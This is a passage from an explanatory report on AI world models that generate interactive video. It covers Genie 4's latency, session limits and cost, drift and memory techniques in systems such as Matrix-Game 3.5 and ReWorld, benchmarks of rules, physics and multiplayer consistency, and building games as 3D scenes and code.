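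By these figures, DreamForge-World produces about 5.8 million pixels a second on its one card, while Matrix-Game 3.0 produces about 4.1 million on each of its nine chips. Matrix-Game 3.0 uses a model nearly four times as large and has a memory of places, which DreamForge-World lacks. Still, the comparison suggests that running at 720p in real time depends a lot on the number of chips. Gao and colleagues also list heavy computing needs as a limitation of their system.

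### Genie 4's speed and limits

Genie 4 runs on Google's servers. Only selected testers could use it when Google announced it on October 28, 2026, according to Gangwar. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on November 18, according to Rivas and Kumar (2026) in *Genie 4 is now available*. Developers gained access a day later, with 720p pictures, sound and live controls, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). Kárník (2026), in *To musíte vyzkoušet*, gives the frame rate as 24 frames per second, the same as Genie 3's.

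The Chinese news site ifeng reported further details of Google DeepMind's terms for developers, some of them taken from Unite.AI. On a fast connection, the picture responds to the keyboard in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, or 5 to 12 frames. A typed change to the scene takes one to two seconds. The controls lag noticeably if the round trip to the server takes more than 150 milliseconds. For now, the service runs only in data centers in the United States. A half-second delay may be tolerable for walking through a landscape, but it would spoil a game that depends on dodging or aiming.

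Sources differ on how long a session can last. According to ifeng, the terms limit a session to 120 seconds, while Google DeepMind's product page lists around a minute of continuous interaction. Both may be right, because ifeng also reported that worlds are most coherent for the first 45 to 90 seconds. The one-minute figure may therefore describe how long quality lasts rather than when the session ends.

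A time limit doesn't necessarily show what a model can do. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 with sessions of a few minutes, but the public version, introduced in Google's *Project Genie*, limited them to 60 seconds. ifeng reported that Google has since raised the limit to three minutes, so Genie 3, the older model, now has longer sessions than the new one.

Even developers on the highest of three paid tiers can run only ten sessions at once and 1,000 a day, so a game built on Genie 4 could serve only ten players at a time. Nobody can return to a world after its session ends. If a player closes the page, the charges continue until the developer's program ends the session.

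### What an hour would cost

Google charges $17.50 per million tokens, or units of model output, for Genie 4's video. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, so at 24 frames a second, one second of video uses 5,760 tokens and costs about ten cents. That comes to $6.05 a minute, or about $12 for a full two-minute session.

An hour would come to 363 dollars. No one can play for an hour without a break, so this means thirty sessions in a row, each of them a new world. (Since Genie 4 accepts pictures as a starting point, a player could begin each session from a screenshot of the last.)

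Ordinary games cost far less. A 70-dollar game played for 50 hours costs 1.40 dollars an hour. Cloud gaming is a closer comparison, because a distant server also draws every frame and streams it to the player. A 20-dollar monthly subscription used for 20 hours a month costs a dollar an hour. Genie 4's price would have to fall by a factor of about 260 to match the purchased game and about 360 to match cloud gaming. Either drop would take more than eight years if the price halved every year, and about two and a half if it fell tenfold every year.

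Lower resolution would not close the gap. Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* lists rates of three cents a second at 360p, ten at 720p and thirty at 4K for a Google model that makes ordinary video clips. Even the 360p rate comes to 108 dollars an hour.

The clip model's prices are another reason not to treat Genie 4's price as a measure of its running cost. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) lists rates for the clip model's text input, text output and video output that are identical to Genie 4's. But a clip can wait in a queue until a chip is free, while a live world needs its chips ready for the whole session, even when the player stands still. Identical prices for such different work suggest that Google applied an existing price list. A developer can use the list price to budget for a prototype, but it doesn't show how many chips a session occupies or whether Google makes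 a profit on it.

Matrix-Game 3.0, an open system, uses nine chips for one player, which would cost 22.50 dollars an hour if a data-center chip rents for 2.50 dollars an hour. At that rate, Genie 4's hourly price of 363 dollars would rent 145 chips. Genie 4 may be a much larger model, but it seems unlikely that one player uses that many chips, so its price is probably well above the cost of the hardware. The Decoder put the cost of Odyssey's simpler video stream at one to two dollars per user-hour in 2025, already close to the price of cloud gaming.

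DreamForge-World would be cheaper still for someone who already owns the graphics card. If the computer draws half a kilowatt and electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of play costs ten cents. The picture is 480p at 14 to 15 frames a second, there is no sound, and new trees can appear while the player is looking the other way.

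## Why do generated worlds drift and forget, and how far has this been fixed?

Generated worlds drift because the model's own errors build up and spoil the picture as play goes on, and they forget places that have left the model's context window. As a player watches a stone cottage with a blue door, drift smears the stones and shifts the colors. Forgetting leaves the picture sharp, but a player who walks away and comes back may find a timber cottage with a green door. Developers have made much more progress against drift. One open system has run for an hour with no visible loss of picture quality, whereas tests of returning to a place last about a minute and still show large differences.

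It was easy to make early systems forget. Willison (2024) noticed that in Oasis, a *Minecraft*-like demo from 2024, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made the model replace the landscape with a new one. A frame full of sky contains almost no information about the landscape, so once such frames fill the context window, the model can't reconstruct it.

Newer systems still drift. Google DeepMind warns that changes in objects and details become more noticeable in Genie 4 as a session runs longer, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower turns from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although Google's prompt said he had none. These are chance observations from shortened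 clips, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

### How small errors grow

Drift starts because the model trains on real footage but then has to continue from frames it generated itself, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Suppose frame 100 comes out slightly too green. The training footage had no such errors, so the model didn't learn to correct them. It carries the tint into frame 101 as if it were part of the scene, and adds a small error of its own.

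A simplified calculation shows what a remedy has to achieve. Let $E_n$ be the error in frame $n$, $e$ the new error that each frame adds, and $r$ the share of the old error that carries over:

$$E_n = r\,E_{n-1} + e$$

If the model copies its history faithfully, $r$ is 1, and after a minute at 24 frames a second the error has reached 1,440 times $e$. If the model removes a tenth of the old error each time, $r$ is 0.9, and the error never exceeds ten times $e$, however long the session lasts. Real errors are more complicated than a single number, but they too stay limited if the model keeps correcting old mistakes as it makes new ones.

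Valevski and colleagues used noise augmentation to train GameNGen, their imitation of *Doom*, to correct errors in past frames instead of copying them. During training, they added a random amount of noise to those frames, gave the model the noise level, and still required a clean next frame. Without this step, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second of play, even when the player stood still.

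But random noise looks like static, while a model's own errors can be smoother, such as a wall that slowly bends. Self Forcing, a method from 2025, exposes the model to those errors during training by having it generate a stretch of video from its own earlier frames, as it would in play. The training program then corrects the result based on whether the frames look like real video in general, because the generated scene has already departed from the recording it could have been compared with. This technique, called distribution matching, also helps make distilled models fast.

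*Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors. Self-Forcing++ extends the method to videos lasting a minute or more. Self Gradient Forcing uses an error in a late frame to adjust how the model makes the earlier frames on which that frame relied.

Matrix-Game 3.5, a later model in the same family as Matrix-Game 3.0, also trains on its own output. A slow teacher model evaluates the frames generated by the student, the model being trained, but the teacher becomes unreliable if it works from the student's faulty history. Qian and colleagues therefore update the student's memory with generated frames and leave the teacher's memory unchanged. They also use a technique related to noise augmentation, in which the student generates each new chunk of video from slightly noisy versions of the preceding chunks. The noise makes the faults in those chunks harder to copy.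 Only the session's first frame stays clean.

Gao and colleagues combine two remedies in LingBot-World 2.0. They mix two kinds of training, which keeps the model from relying too heavily on its history. Both kinds are built into a single attention mask, which specifies which frames can influence one another. They also train the fast version of the model on long stretches of its own output. They report no separate measurements of the two remedies, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

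### An hour of steady pictures

Gao and colleagues tested LingBot-World 2.0's stability by generating one unbroken session of more than an hour and judging it by eye. They present sample frames from 60 minutes of video, covering 20 scenarios, and report no decline in quality. They conclude that the stability is a structural property of the model rather than the result of a lucky clip.

One session judged by the system's own builders is weak evidence for that conclusion. It covered twenty scenarios in an hour, an average of three minutes each, so it doesn't show that any one place can stay stable for an hour. The result is still a large advance over comparable earlier models, which decayed within seconds or a few minutes.

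Researchers have measured shorter sessions. In a one-minute test by Qian and colleagues, software rated picture quality in the first and last ten seconds. On the easier of two sets of camera routes, the open model HY-WorldPlay fell from 70.1 to 46.5 points and Matrix-Game 3.5 from 73.8 to 70.6. The first LingBot-World barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.4.

A generated world can look stable even when its places change. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that once a region has left the context window, LingBot-World 2.0 tends to regenerate it when the player returns instead of recalling it, so the cottage's blue door could come back green even though the picture is still sharp. They call the world "persistent in appearance but not in identity". Over very long sessions, characters can also change slightly and the art style can shift, even though the paper describes its worlds as "drift-free".

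### The cost of keeping every frame

The simplest fix for forgetting would be to keep the whole session in the context window. For billing, Google DeepMind counts 5,760 tokens per second of Genie 4 video, or about 346,000 a minute and 21 million an hour. The model may divide up its video differently, so these figures only illustrate how much the window might have to hold.

Attention compares every new token with every earlier one. With a minute of history, each second of new video would require about two billion comparisons (5,760 new tokens times 346,000 earlier ones) every time a layer of the network computed attention. With an hour of history, producing the same second of video would require about 119 billion comparisons, 60 times as many, and the stored keys and values would take up 60 times the space. Genie 4 instead uses a rolling window, in which new frames replace old ones, and its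 sessions end within a couple of minutes anyway.

Developers have tried several ways around this problem. A longer context window only delays the forgetting. Genie 3 has a visual memory of one minute, so a place can still disappear during a longer walk.

Another approach is to archive old frames and retrieve them by camera position, as Matrix-Game 3.0 does. When the player returns to the cottage, the model receives an old frame of it along with the most recent frames. But the model receives the whole old frame, as seen from its original viewpoint. If the player now approaches from the side, the model has to infer how the front wall looks from there.

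A system can also build a 3D map of the surfaces seen so far, as points or splats. This fixes the position of the door in space, but a map of what has already appeared is less useful for new or changing things. (If an ordinary engine draws the whole world from such a map, the system has moved to the scene-and-code route.)

Compressed caches store the past in a smaller form. RELIC, a 2025 model, compresses its history into a limited number of latent tokens. This saves space, but a cottage seen earlier no longer has an explicit location in the record, so the network has to learn to find it.

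### Patches with a place in space

Matrix-Game 3.5 combines retrieval with a 3D map. It stores patches, small pieces of past frames in latent form, each with its own position in the world. To find the positions, separate software estimates where the camera was and how far away each visible surface lay. The geometry is that of a simple camera:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

Here $u$ is a point's distance from the center of the picture, in pixels, $X$ is its distance to one side of the camera's line of sight, and $Z$ is its distance ahead of the camera. The focal length $f$, also in pixels, describes how strongly the camera magnifies.

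Suppose the blue door first appeared 200 pixels to the right of center, it was ten meters ahead, and $f$ is 1,000. This places the door two meters to the right of the camera's line of sight. Later the player returns to a spot five meters closer, facing the same way. $Z$ is now 5, so the door should appear 400 pixels to the right of center, and the system puts its stored patches there before the model generates the frame. If the camera has also turned, the system first has to rotate the door's coordinates to match the new view.

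If several patches land on the same spot, the system keeps the one nearest the camera, because near surfaces hide far ones. For each new latent, it uses at most five past frames. It starts with the frame that covers most of the view, then adds whichever frame fills most of the remaining gaps. Surfaces that no stored frame shows, such as the back of the cottage, stay empty for the model to fill in. The patches guide the model but don't fully determine the picture, so it can still add something new at the player's request.

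Moving things would corrupt this store. A dog crossing the yard would leave patches at every point along its path, and the player might return to find several ghostly copies of it. The system therefore detects people, vehicles and animals, checks whether each stays in the same place in space from frame to frame, and stores only those that do, such as parked cars.

The player's character has a separate record of four reference images. In side-by-side examples from Qian and colleagues, these images preserve details such as a soldier's vest, which otherwise change over 300 to 400 frames. Other moving figures have no such record, so the dog may look different when it reappears.

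The patches depend on estimated geometry, so if the camera's route passes through a wall, the model has to invent what lies on the other side with little to constrain it. The resulting inconsistencies can build up until the scene collapses. Matrix-Game 3.5 can optionally use a rough 3D map of occupied space to steer the camera along the wall instead.

The one-minute test also compared frames that a model generated at different times from nearly the same camera position. One of its measures, SSIM, measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical frames. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the highest SSIM, 0.44 on the easier routes and 0.41 on the harder ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.32 for Matrix-Game 3.0. On the two other similarity measures, at least one rival did better on each set of routes.

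All these scores come from the slow version of the model, before distillation. The fast version reaches 20 frames a second at 720p on a single H100 chip. Qian and colleagues give no scores for its memory, only sample frames, so the numbers don't show how consistent places stay in the version people can play.

### Twelve chunks, however long the session

The model in *ReWorld* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its memory the same size however long the session lasts. It divides video into chunks of about two thirds of a second and caches 12 past chunks, or about eight seconds of video. The cache always contains the first chunk of the session, which anchors the layout of the scene, and the five most recent ones. The other six are landmarks, older chunks from when the camera was near its current position.

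The landmarks come from a bank of at most 30, which the system keeps in the computer's main memory to save space on the graphics chip. A chunk that drops out of the recent five enters the bank only if the camera has traveled far enough since the last landmark. An alternative rule, which admitted a chunk only if it showed a new place, covered only about 64% of distant returns in a simulation. When the bank is full, the system discards the landmark with the closest neighbor, but never the first two.

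A model trained only on continuous footage performs poorly when its history is full of gaps. Chen and colleagues therefore hide a random half of the past chunks at each training step. They also follow some Unreal Engine clips with the same footage in reverse, so that the camera goes back the way it came and the model gets examples of the same place appearing twice.

Making a model follow camera commands more accurately can weaken its memory. When Chen and colleagues fed the player's camera commands directly into the model, the average error in the camera's direction fell from 17.7 to 13.2 degrees, but image similarity (SSIM) on returning to a place also fell, from 0.390 to 0.338. They then restricted how much history the model's 24 attention heads, the parallel parts of its attention mechanism, could use during training. At each training step, six heads can use the whole history and the other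 18 only the last two seconds, and the choice of heads keeps changing. This raised SSIM to 0.375 and reduced the direction error slightly, to 12.9 degrees.

In the longest test, the camera travels out along a route and back the same way in 64 seconds. Software then compares early frames with those from the same positions on the way back. Chen and colleagues ran the test at four lengths with five ways of storing the past. The table gives the SSIM scores.

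| What the model can use | 16 s | 32 s | 48 s | 64 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entire history | 0.446 | 0.423 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 12 chunks, with the nearest landmarks | 0.436 | 0.393 | 0.394 | 0.375 |
| 12 chunks, with six fixed landmarks | 0.438 | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.363 |
| 12 chunks, with older ones averaged together | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.347 | 0.354 |
| 12 chunks, the first and the most recent | 0.413 | 0.369 | 0.351 | 0.348 |

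Keeping everything works best until the chip runs out of memory, which happens before the 48-second mark. Retrieving the nearest landmarks then scores highest, but its lead at 64 seconds is small, 0.375 against 0.348 for a cache of mostly recent chunks. That simpler cache also keeps the session's first chunk, so it retains some evidence of the starting view. The landmarks add a modest but fairly steady improvement beyond what that chunk provides.

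### What a similarity score can measure

The pictures may look better than you would expect from an SSIM score of 0.375. SSIM compares patterns of light and dark in matching parts of two frames, so the score falls if the camera returns slightly to the left of its starting point, even when every object is correct. Another measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the frames pixel by pixel and has the same weakness.

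Other scores penalize small differences less. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two frames would look to a person. A score based on DINO, a network trained on images, indicates whether the scene's layout is the same. In a separate 16-second test, ReWorld scored only 0.384 for SSIM but 0.932 out of 1 for layout. It apparently rebuilt the right kind of place in roughly the right arrangement, but with many differences in detail.

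All these scores improve when the camera hardly moves, since a frozen picture would match itself perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore also publish how far the scenery moved across the screen. HY-WorldPlay beat ReWorld on every score in the 16-second test, with an SSIM of 0.427, but its scenery moved only 210 pixels on the outward trip, compared with 615 for ReWorld.

Results from one test may not hold in another. The first LingBot-World was among the best at returning to a place in the one-minute test by Qian and colleagues. In the 16-second test it had the lowest layout score of all seven systems, 0.509, though its scenery also moved the farthest. The tests used different routes, and the two groups may not have run the same version of the model.

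### Broken windows, wandering dogs and the next day

In these tests, only the camera changes. ReWorld chooses its landmarks by camera position alone, so if the player breaks the cottage's window, leaves and comes back, the cache may contain the window both whole and broken. The selection rule doesn't favor the later version. Chen and colleagues name changing scenes and richer interaction as the next step.

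In Matrix-Game 3.5, the rule that the nearest surface takes priority could even favor the older version. Suppose one stored frame shows a closed door and a later one shows the room behind it through the open doorway. If the system draws on both frames, it will supply the model with patches of the closed door, because the door is nearer to the camera than the room.

A text description of the scene can preserve some changes. In Matrix-Game 3.5, a vision-language model rewrites this description before each new segment of video and includes earlier events in it. In one minute-long demonstration, a volcano that the user requested once stays in the scene until the end. This method works better for things that are easy to describe, such as a volcano, than for fine visual details, such as the exact pattern of cracks in a window.

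Some things should look different when the player returns. A fire should have burned down, and a dog that ran behind the barn should have come out on the other side. A similarity score counts such changes as errors, as Qian and colleagues point out for plants and weather. They also list characters that keep developing while out of view as future work. Testing this would require a separate source for the right answer, such as where the dog should be after ten seconds, because an earlier frame can't provide it.

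Popular AI proposes more direct tests. A tester could put an object behind a wall, walk away, return, and check that the same object is still there. A software agent could pick something up, put it down, do several other things and then go back to it. Counting failures over many runs would show how reliably a world keeps track of visible objects. Facts that never appear on screen, such as whether a door is locked, need other tests.

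Long absences are also untested. The longest of these return trips took 64 seconds, and the hour-long LingBot-World 2.0 session tested picture quality, not return trips. At ReWorld's rate, an hour of play produces about 5,400 chunks, but its bank holds only 30. A player who explored widely would soon have visited places with no landmark in the bank. A larger bank would help, but the system would still have to tell old states of a place from new ones.

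To let a player return the next day, a system would also have to save its stored frames or patches with their camera positions, then reload them.

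## Can a generated world keep rules, score and causes straight?

A video model can't reliably keep rules, score and causes straight on its own. Many of the facts a game depends on never appear on screen, so a model that works from recent frames can lose them even if it remembers every place perfectly. Video models also imitate physics unevenly, and when two players share a world, their views often don't match. The best results so far come from systems in which ordinary code determines what happens and the video model only draws it.

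### The key and the locked door

Suppose a player picks up a key, walks for five minutes and reaches a locked door. At 24 frames a second, the walk lasts 7,200 frames. If the model can use only the last minute, or 1,440 frames, the frames that showed the player taking the key left its context window four minutes ago.

Another player takes the same walk but leaves the key where it was. When this player reaches the door, the last 1,440 frames can be identical to the first player's, and so can the key press. The model therefore draws an opening door with the same probability, $q$, for both players. It should open the door for one and keep it shut for the other, and its chance of getting both right is

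$$q(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The best case is $q = 1/2$, a coin toss. More training can't raise this limit, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the two players apart.

A game engine needs only one variable, such as `has_key`, to record that the player has taken a key. That variable stays true whether the player then walks for five minutes or five weeks.

Games can avoid part of this problem by displaying hidden state on the screen. If a small key appears in the corner after the player picks one up, the model can copy it from frame to frame and no longer needs the frames that showed the pickup. *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar in a model of two-player *Minecraft*, where the inventory counter changes after a player places a block. But the counter is only an image, so if a 9 blurs into an 8, the player loses a block and the system has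 no separate record to correct the error. Games also can't display everything, because some facts, such as whether a chest is trapped, need to stay hidden from the player.

### Knowing the rule and drawing the wrong ending

Giving the model the missing fact does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of test cases for *State World Models*. Both cases in a pair start from the same picture and action, but one hidden value differs, so the rules require different endings. For example, a chest should open only for a player who has the key. The written instructions gave each model the hidden value and the part of the rule that applied. Another AI model judged the endings.

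The two best of 11 video models, both ordinary generators that turn a picture into a clip, got both endings right in only 32% of pairs. Among the seven interactive world models, the best reached 26%, LingBot-World 2.0 reached 16%, and two never got a pair right. A model without the hidden value could average at most 25%, so being given it in writing helped even the best models only a little.

Zhang and colleagues then spelled out the required ending for MiniMax-H3, one of the two leaders, and its score rose to 64%. But the forbidden ending often appeared somewhere in the clip too. For example, a chest that should stay locked opens and then closes again. Only 4% of pairs had the right endings and no trace of the wrong ones.

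The same video model scored 92%, or 90% by the stricter standard, when it worked inside a program that ran the rules. Before play, a coding agent writes the rules and a list of the facts to track. When the player acts, the program applies the rules, updates the facts and writes an instruction describing the result. The video model generates a clip from that instruction. A vision-language model then analyzes the clip and can propose further updates, but the program rejects any that break the rules. If the video shows a chest opening for a player without a key, the program logs a drawing error and keeps the chest locked.

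### Physics by law or by example

Rules about keys and chests vary from game to game, but gravity and collisions appear in almost all footage, so a model has far more chances to learn them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of learning by training video models on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple mechanical laws. The models did very well on cases like those in training and failed on cases outside that range. They imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general law, giving the most weight to color, followed by size, speed and shape.

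*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists Physics-IQ among the physics benchmarks for generated video. In 2025, Physics-IQ moved from simulations to filmed experiments, giving models the start of a real recording to continue. How realistic the resulting video looked was largely unrelated to how well it followed the physics.

Scores have since improved, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took measurements from 1,280 generated videos instead of having another model judge them. Their 40 tasks include mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and surface tension. The best of eight video models scored 57.76 out of 100.

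Nobody steers the camera in those clips, but *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 interactive world models on 300 tasks designed to last one to three minutes. Each scene had a checklist of what should happen in it, and a vision-language model scored every item from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the share of turning commands that the camera followed.

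| Model | Gravity, collisions, solid walls | Effects such as shadows and reflections | Ongoing change, such as melting | Turns followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 67.4 | 55.3 | 21.6 | Not measured |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 63.1 | 60.8 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| DreamX-World | 46.1 | 56.3 | 35.7 | 90.3 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 44.1 | 32.6 | 14.2 | 88.2 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 95.6 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 90.2 |

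Accurate steering seems to be a poor indicator of whether a model gets physics right, such as keeping walls solid. Matrix-Game 3.0 turned correctly more than 90% of the time but scored near the bottom on physics. All 12 models had trouble with changes that should continue on their own. Ice that should be melting, for example, tends to stay as it is. The highest score on this measure was DreamX-World's 35.7.

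The ranking seems trustworthy, because three people put ten of the models in nearly the same order as the automatic judge did on a sample of 40 tasks. Genie 3's lead is less certain, because its sessions stopped at 60 seconds, which left less time for errors. Wang and colleagues did not test Genie 4.

Models that usually draw collisions well still get some wrong. Gao and colleagues report that characters and objects in LingBot-World 2.0 sometimes pass through one another, which they attribute to the model learning from pixels alone, with no explicit geometry or collision rules. Google DeepMind's launch videos for Genie 4 show convincing collisions, but Popular AI argues that one watermelon bursting believably doesn't show that mass and force stay consistent over hundreds of attempts.

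Object permanence, the continued existence of things that are out of sight, is harder still. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) cites earlier work on tracking objects into containers and behind obstacles, which found that video transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, were far from achieving object permanence. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tests whether events run to their conclusion while the camera is elsewhere, and finds that different kinds of models fail. Increasing the video model Wan from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters didn't help; its score for the state of things when the camera returned fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

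### A director for the video model

Some developers leave cause and effect to a director model, a language or vision-language model that plans events and their consequences while the video model draws them. In LingBot-World 2.0, the director is a vision-language model that proposes events for the current scene. It can also pick out single objects, such as a door or a football, which separate software tracks from one chunk of video to the next. If the player chooses to push the door, the director works out what state the door should then be in and describes it in text, which the video model turns into frames. Gao and colleagues give examples of this but no success rate.

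Genie 4 divides the work in a similar way. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini interprets the player's requests and adjusts its plans as the world changes. Popular AI identifies the planner as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which processes the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether each one has happened. In a robotics experiment, a different Gemini model writes a plan with several steps, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while the simulation runs.

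The language model helps make up for a weakness in the video model, which continues a scene with whatever tended to follow in its training footage. The language model can infer that a torch dropped in a hayloft will start a fire and that the horses below need to get out. By checking the frames, the system may also detect that a requested event never happened and request it again.

But a director doesn't automatically store anything. LingBot-World 2.0's director works from the current frame, so when the player reaches the locked door, it has no more information about the key than the video model has. Google has published too little about how Genie 4 works to tell how much Gemini retains. A director could keep written notes, such as "the player has the iron key", but someone has to keep them correct. If the player sells the key to a guard, two entries have to change, and the guard should then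 be able to open the door.

*World Agent* (2026) tests language models on this kind of bookkeeping. Characters such as a courier and a guard act in a world, and a separate model has to record every event in an explicit list of facts, with the correct causes, order and duration. In the hardest version, the model gets only a map and must work out the items and rules. Even a perfect record would not guarantee correct video, because the video models that Zhang and colleagues tested were given the relevant fact in writing and still usually got one of the two endings wrong.

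### Two players, one door

A game engine draws both players' views of a door from the same record, so the views agree by default. Two video models running separately would each draw a plausible door, but nothing would make the two doors match.

One solution is to generate both players' views together. Multiverse, which Savva and colleagues call the only multiplayer video world model before their own, Solaris, stacks the two players' frames into a single input. Its training data came from one race track in *Gran Turismo 4*. Solaris models the much more open world of *Minecraft*. To train it, Savva and colleagues programmed pairs of bots to build, fight, travel and mine together, and recorded 12.64 million frames. The network relates every patch of one player's view to patches of the other's, and labels each patch with the player it belongs to.

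Savva and colleagues also tried Multiverse's stacking in their own model. In one test, one player built a simple shape while the other watched. The watcher ended up seeing a structure in 20.8% of cases with Solaris and in none with stacking. In another test, both players turned at once, and their new views should have been similar if they turned to the same side and different if they turned to opposite sides. Solaris got this right 71.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for stacking, which is about as good as guessing. Solaris works from only 24 past frames, or 1.2 seconds of play. The researchers acknowledge that it loses track of what the players share once they are out of each other's sight.

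*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Solaris and a rival, Gamma-World, with the real *Minecraft* engine on 495 two-player cases. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for four of the ten tests and the overall average.

| Test | Real engine | Solaris | Gamma-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's controls don't affect the other's view | 93.9 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Both views show the same change to a block | 86.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
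| The change is still there when the other player returns | 86.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Both players place a block on the same spot at once | 83.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of all ten tests | 91.7 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

The second row includes a counting test, because both views must show the expected number of changed blocks. The real engine keeps a single state by design, so the points it loses probably come from the measurement. The world models' scores for lasting changes, 2 and 8, don't only measure whether changes last, because sometimes a model never places the block and the other player has nothing to find. Still, a score of 8 means only 4 successes in 50 attempts. The first row involves a stranger problem, in which a player who touches nothing may see the view move because the other player is walking.

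Generating the views together also takes more computation with each added player. If every patch is compared with every other, four players need 16 times as many comparisons as one. The alternative is to give each player a separate video model and connect the models through shared data. In *MultiGen* (2026), each player's model reads and writes a shared external record of the world, at about 20 frames a second on one A100 chip per player. In *WorldCast* (2026), each player's machine estimates that player's position from the generated video and the controls, then sends it to the other machines, whose models use it to draw the player in the right place. Both systems keep part of the world as data outside the video, much as a game engine does.

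### Is an explorable scene a game?

Popular AI argues that Genie 4 can't yet replace a game engine. Critics can go further and say that a place to walk around in isn't a game. In a conventional game, a giant might have 500 points of health and a sword might take off 25 per blow. If players find the 20-blow fight tedious, a designer can change 25 to 50 and shorten it to ten. A pure video model has no such number to change. The giant falls at whatever point looks plausible based on the fights in the training footage.

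Fairness suffers for the same reason, since two players who land identical blows may get different results. Bugs are also hard to fix. If a tester reports that the giant died after three blows, the developers could in principle replay the session exactly, with the same key presses and random noise. But fixing this fight would mean retraining the model, which could disrupt other fights. The game also needs a goal, so something has to determine whether the player has won.

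A director model could set goals and judge whether the player has met them. This is flexible and quick to set up, but its judgments may vary from one fight to the next, which makes it less suited to keeping a game balanced and fair. Ordinary code is the stronger option. Zhang and colleagues used their rule-running program for three small games: a town to explore, a dating story and a duel with health points and mana. The games ran for 11 to 29 turns on the same video model without further training, and each needed only a new set of rules, including the conditions for winning. *WorldRuler* (2026) adds a way to save and restore a session. It stores the rules and facts, along with the progress of unfinished events and the objects they apply to, so a half-shut gate could keep closing after a reload.

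This is a good reply, but it concedes much of the criticism. Once code settles who wins, the video model is there to draw the result, and the critics are right about video models by themselves while being wrong about systems that contain one. (For some of the uses that Google DeepMind suggests for Genie 4, such as filmmaking and spatial design, nobody needs to win anything.)

Even with the rules in code, 4% of the clips in Zhang and colleagues' test lacked the right ending. At that rate, a player who tried 50 chests would find about two that looked open but were locked, or the reverse. The program also works in turns, with a clip of a few seconds for each action, so the test doesn't show whether the method could keep up with live play. Its rules are also fixed before play begins, so a player can't pick a lock with a hairpin unless a person or a coding agent has already written a rule for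 that.

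## Can AI build the world as 3D scenes and code instead?

AI can furnish 3D rooms whose contents stay put under simulated gravity, and coding agents can build small games that run. The AI does its work before play starts, and an ordinary game engine then keeps track of the places and enforces the rules. But in a 2026 test on five engines, an automatic player reached the ending in only 16% of the games that agents had built on their own. New content also takes minutes or hours to generate, while a video model needs seconds.

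### From a request to a running game

Suppose someone asks for an aquarium where the player has to find a key and free an octopus. A language model first plans the rooms, what the player must do and what counts as winning. The system turns this plan into a layout with sizes and positions. It then finds or generates a 3D model for each object and writes the scripts, including one that opens the octopus tank only for a player who has the key.

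The system then runs and tests the game and repairs what fails. If the key is inside a wall, the scripts will run without errors, but nobody can finish the game. The agent has to find the problem by looking at the scene or playing the game, move the key, and check that the change broke nothing else.

### The research system named Holodeck

*Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) automates the early steps of building furnished rooms for training software agents. Given a request such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat", the language model GPT-4 proposes rectangular rooms, materials, doors and windows. It then lists objects with their dimensions, such as a cat tower of 60 by 60 by 180 centimeters. For each object, a search program picks the closest match in appearance, description and size from a library of 51,464 ready-made 3D models.

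Language models that choose coordinates directly tend to make furniture overlap or stick out of the room. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 state relations, such as "coffee table, in front of, sofa", and left the coordinates to a second search program. In symbols, the program looks for the layout $L$ that achieves

$$\max_{L}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[L \text{ satisfies } c_k\big]$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_K$ are the relations GPT-4 specified, and the bracket equals 1 when a relation holds and 0 when it doesn't. The program considers only layouts with no collisions and nothing outside the walls. It places one anchor object, perhaps the sofa, then tries positions for the others and backtracks when it gets stuck. After 30 seconds it returns the best layout it has found. In a narrow room, the coffee table may end up beside the sofa, which breaks a relation, but the two shouldn't overlap.

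Yang and colleagues compared Holodeck with ProcTHOR, which generates scenes from hand-written rules, using 120 pairs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Graduate students preferred Holodeck's room overall in 64.4% of judgments and its layout in 56.9%. They judged overhead images, so the comparison didn't test whether objects would stay in place, such as a lamp on a table.

In *SceneSmith*, Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026) added physical properties to Holodeck's rooms and ran them in a simulator, where only 31.9% of the objects stayed in place. With their own system, also called SceneSmith, 95.6% did, and each room had three times as many objects (71 against 23). Part of that advantage comes from a finishing step that separates overlapping objects and lets everything settle under gravity. People also found SceneSmith's rooms more realistic than Holodeck's in 88.6% of comparisons.

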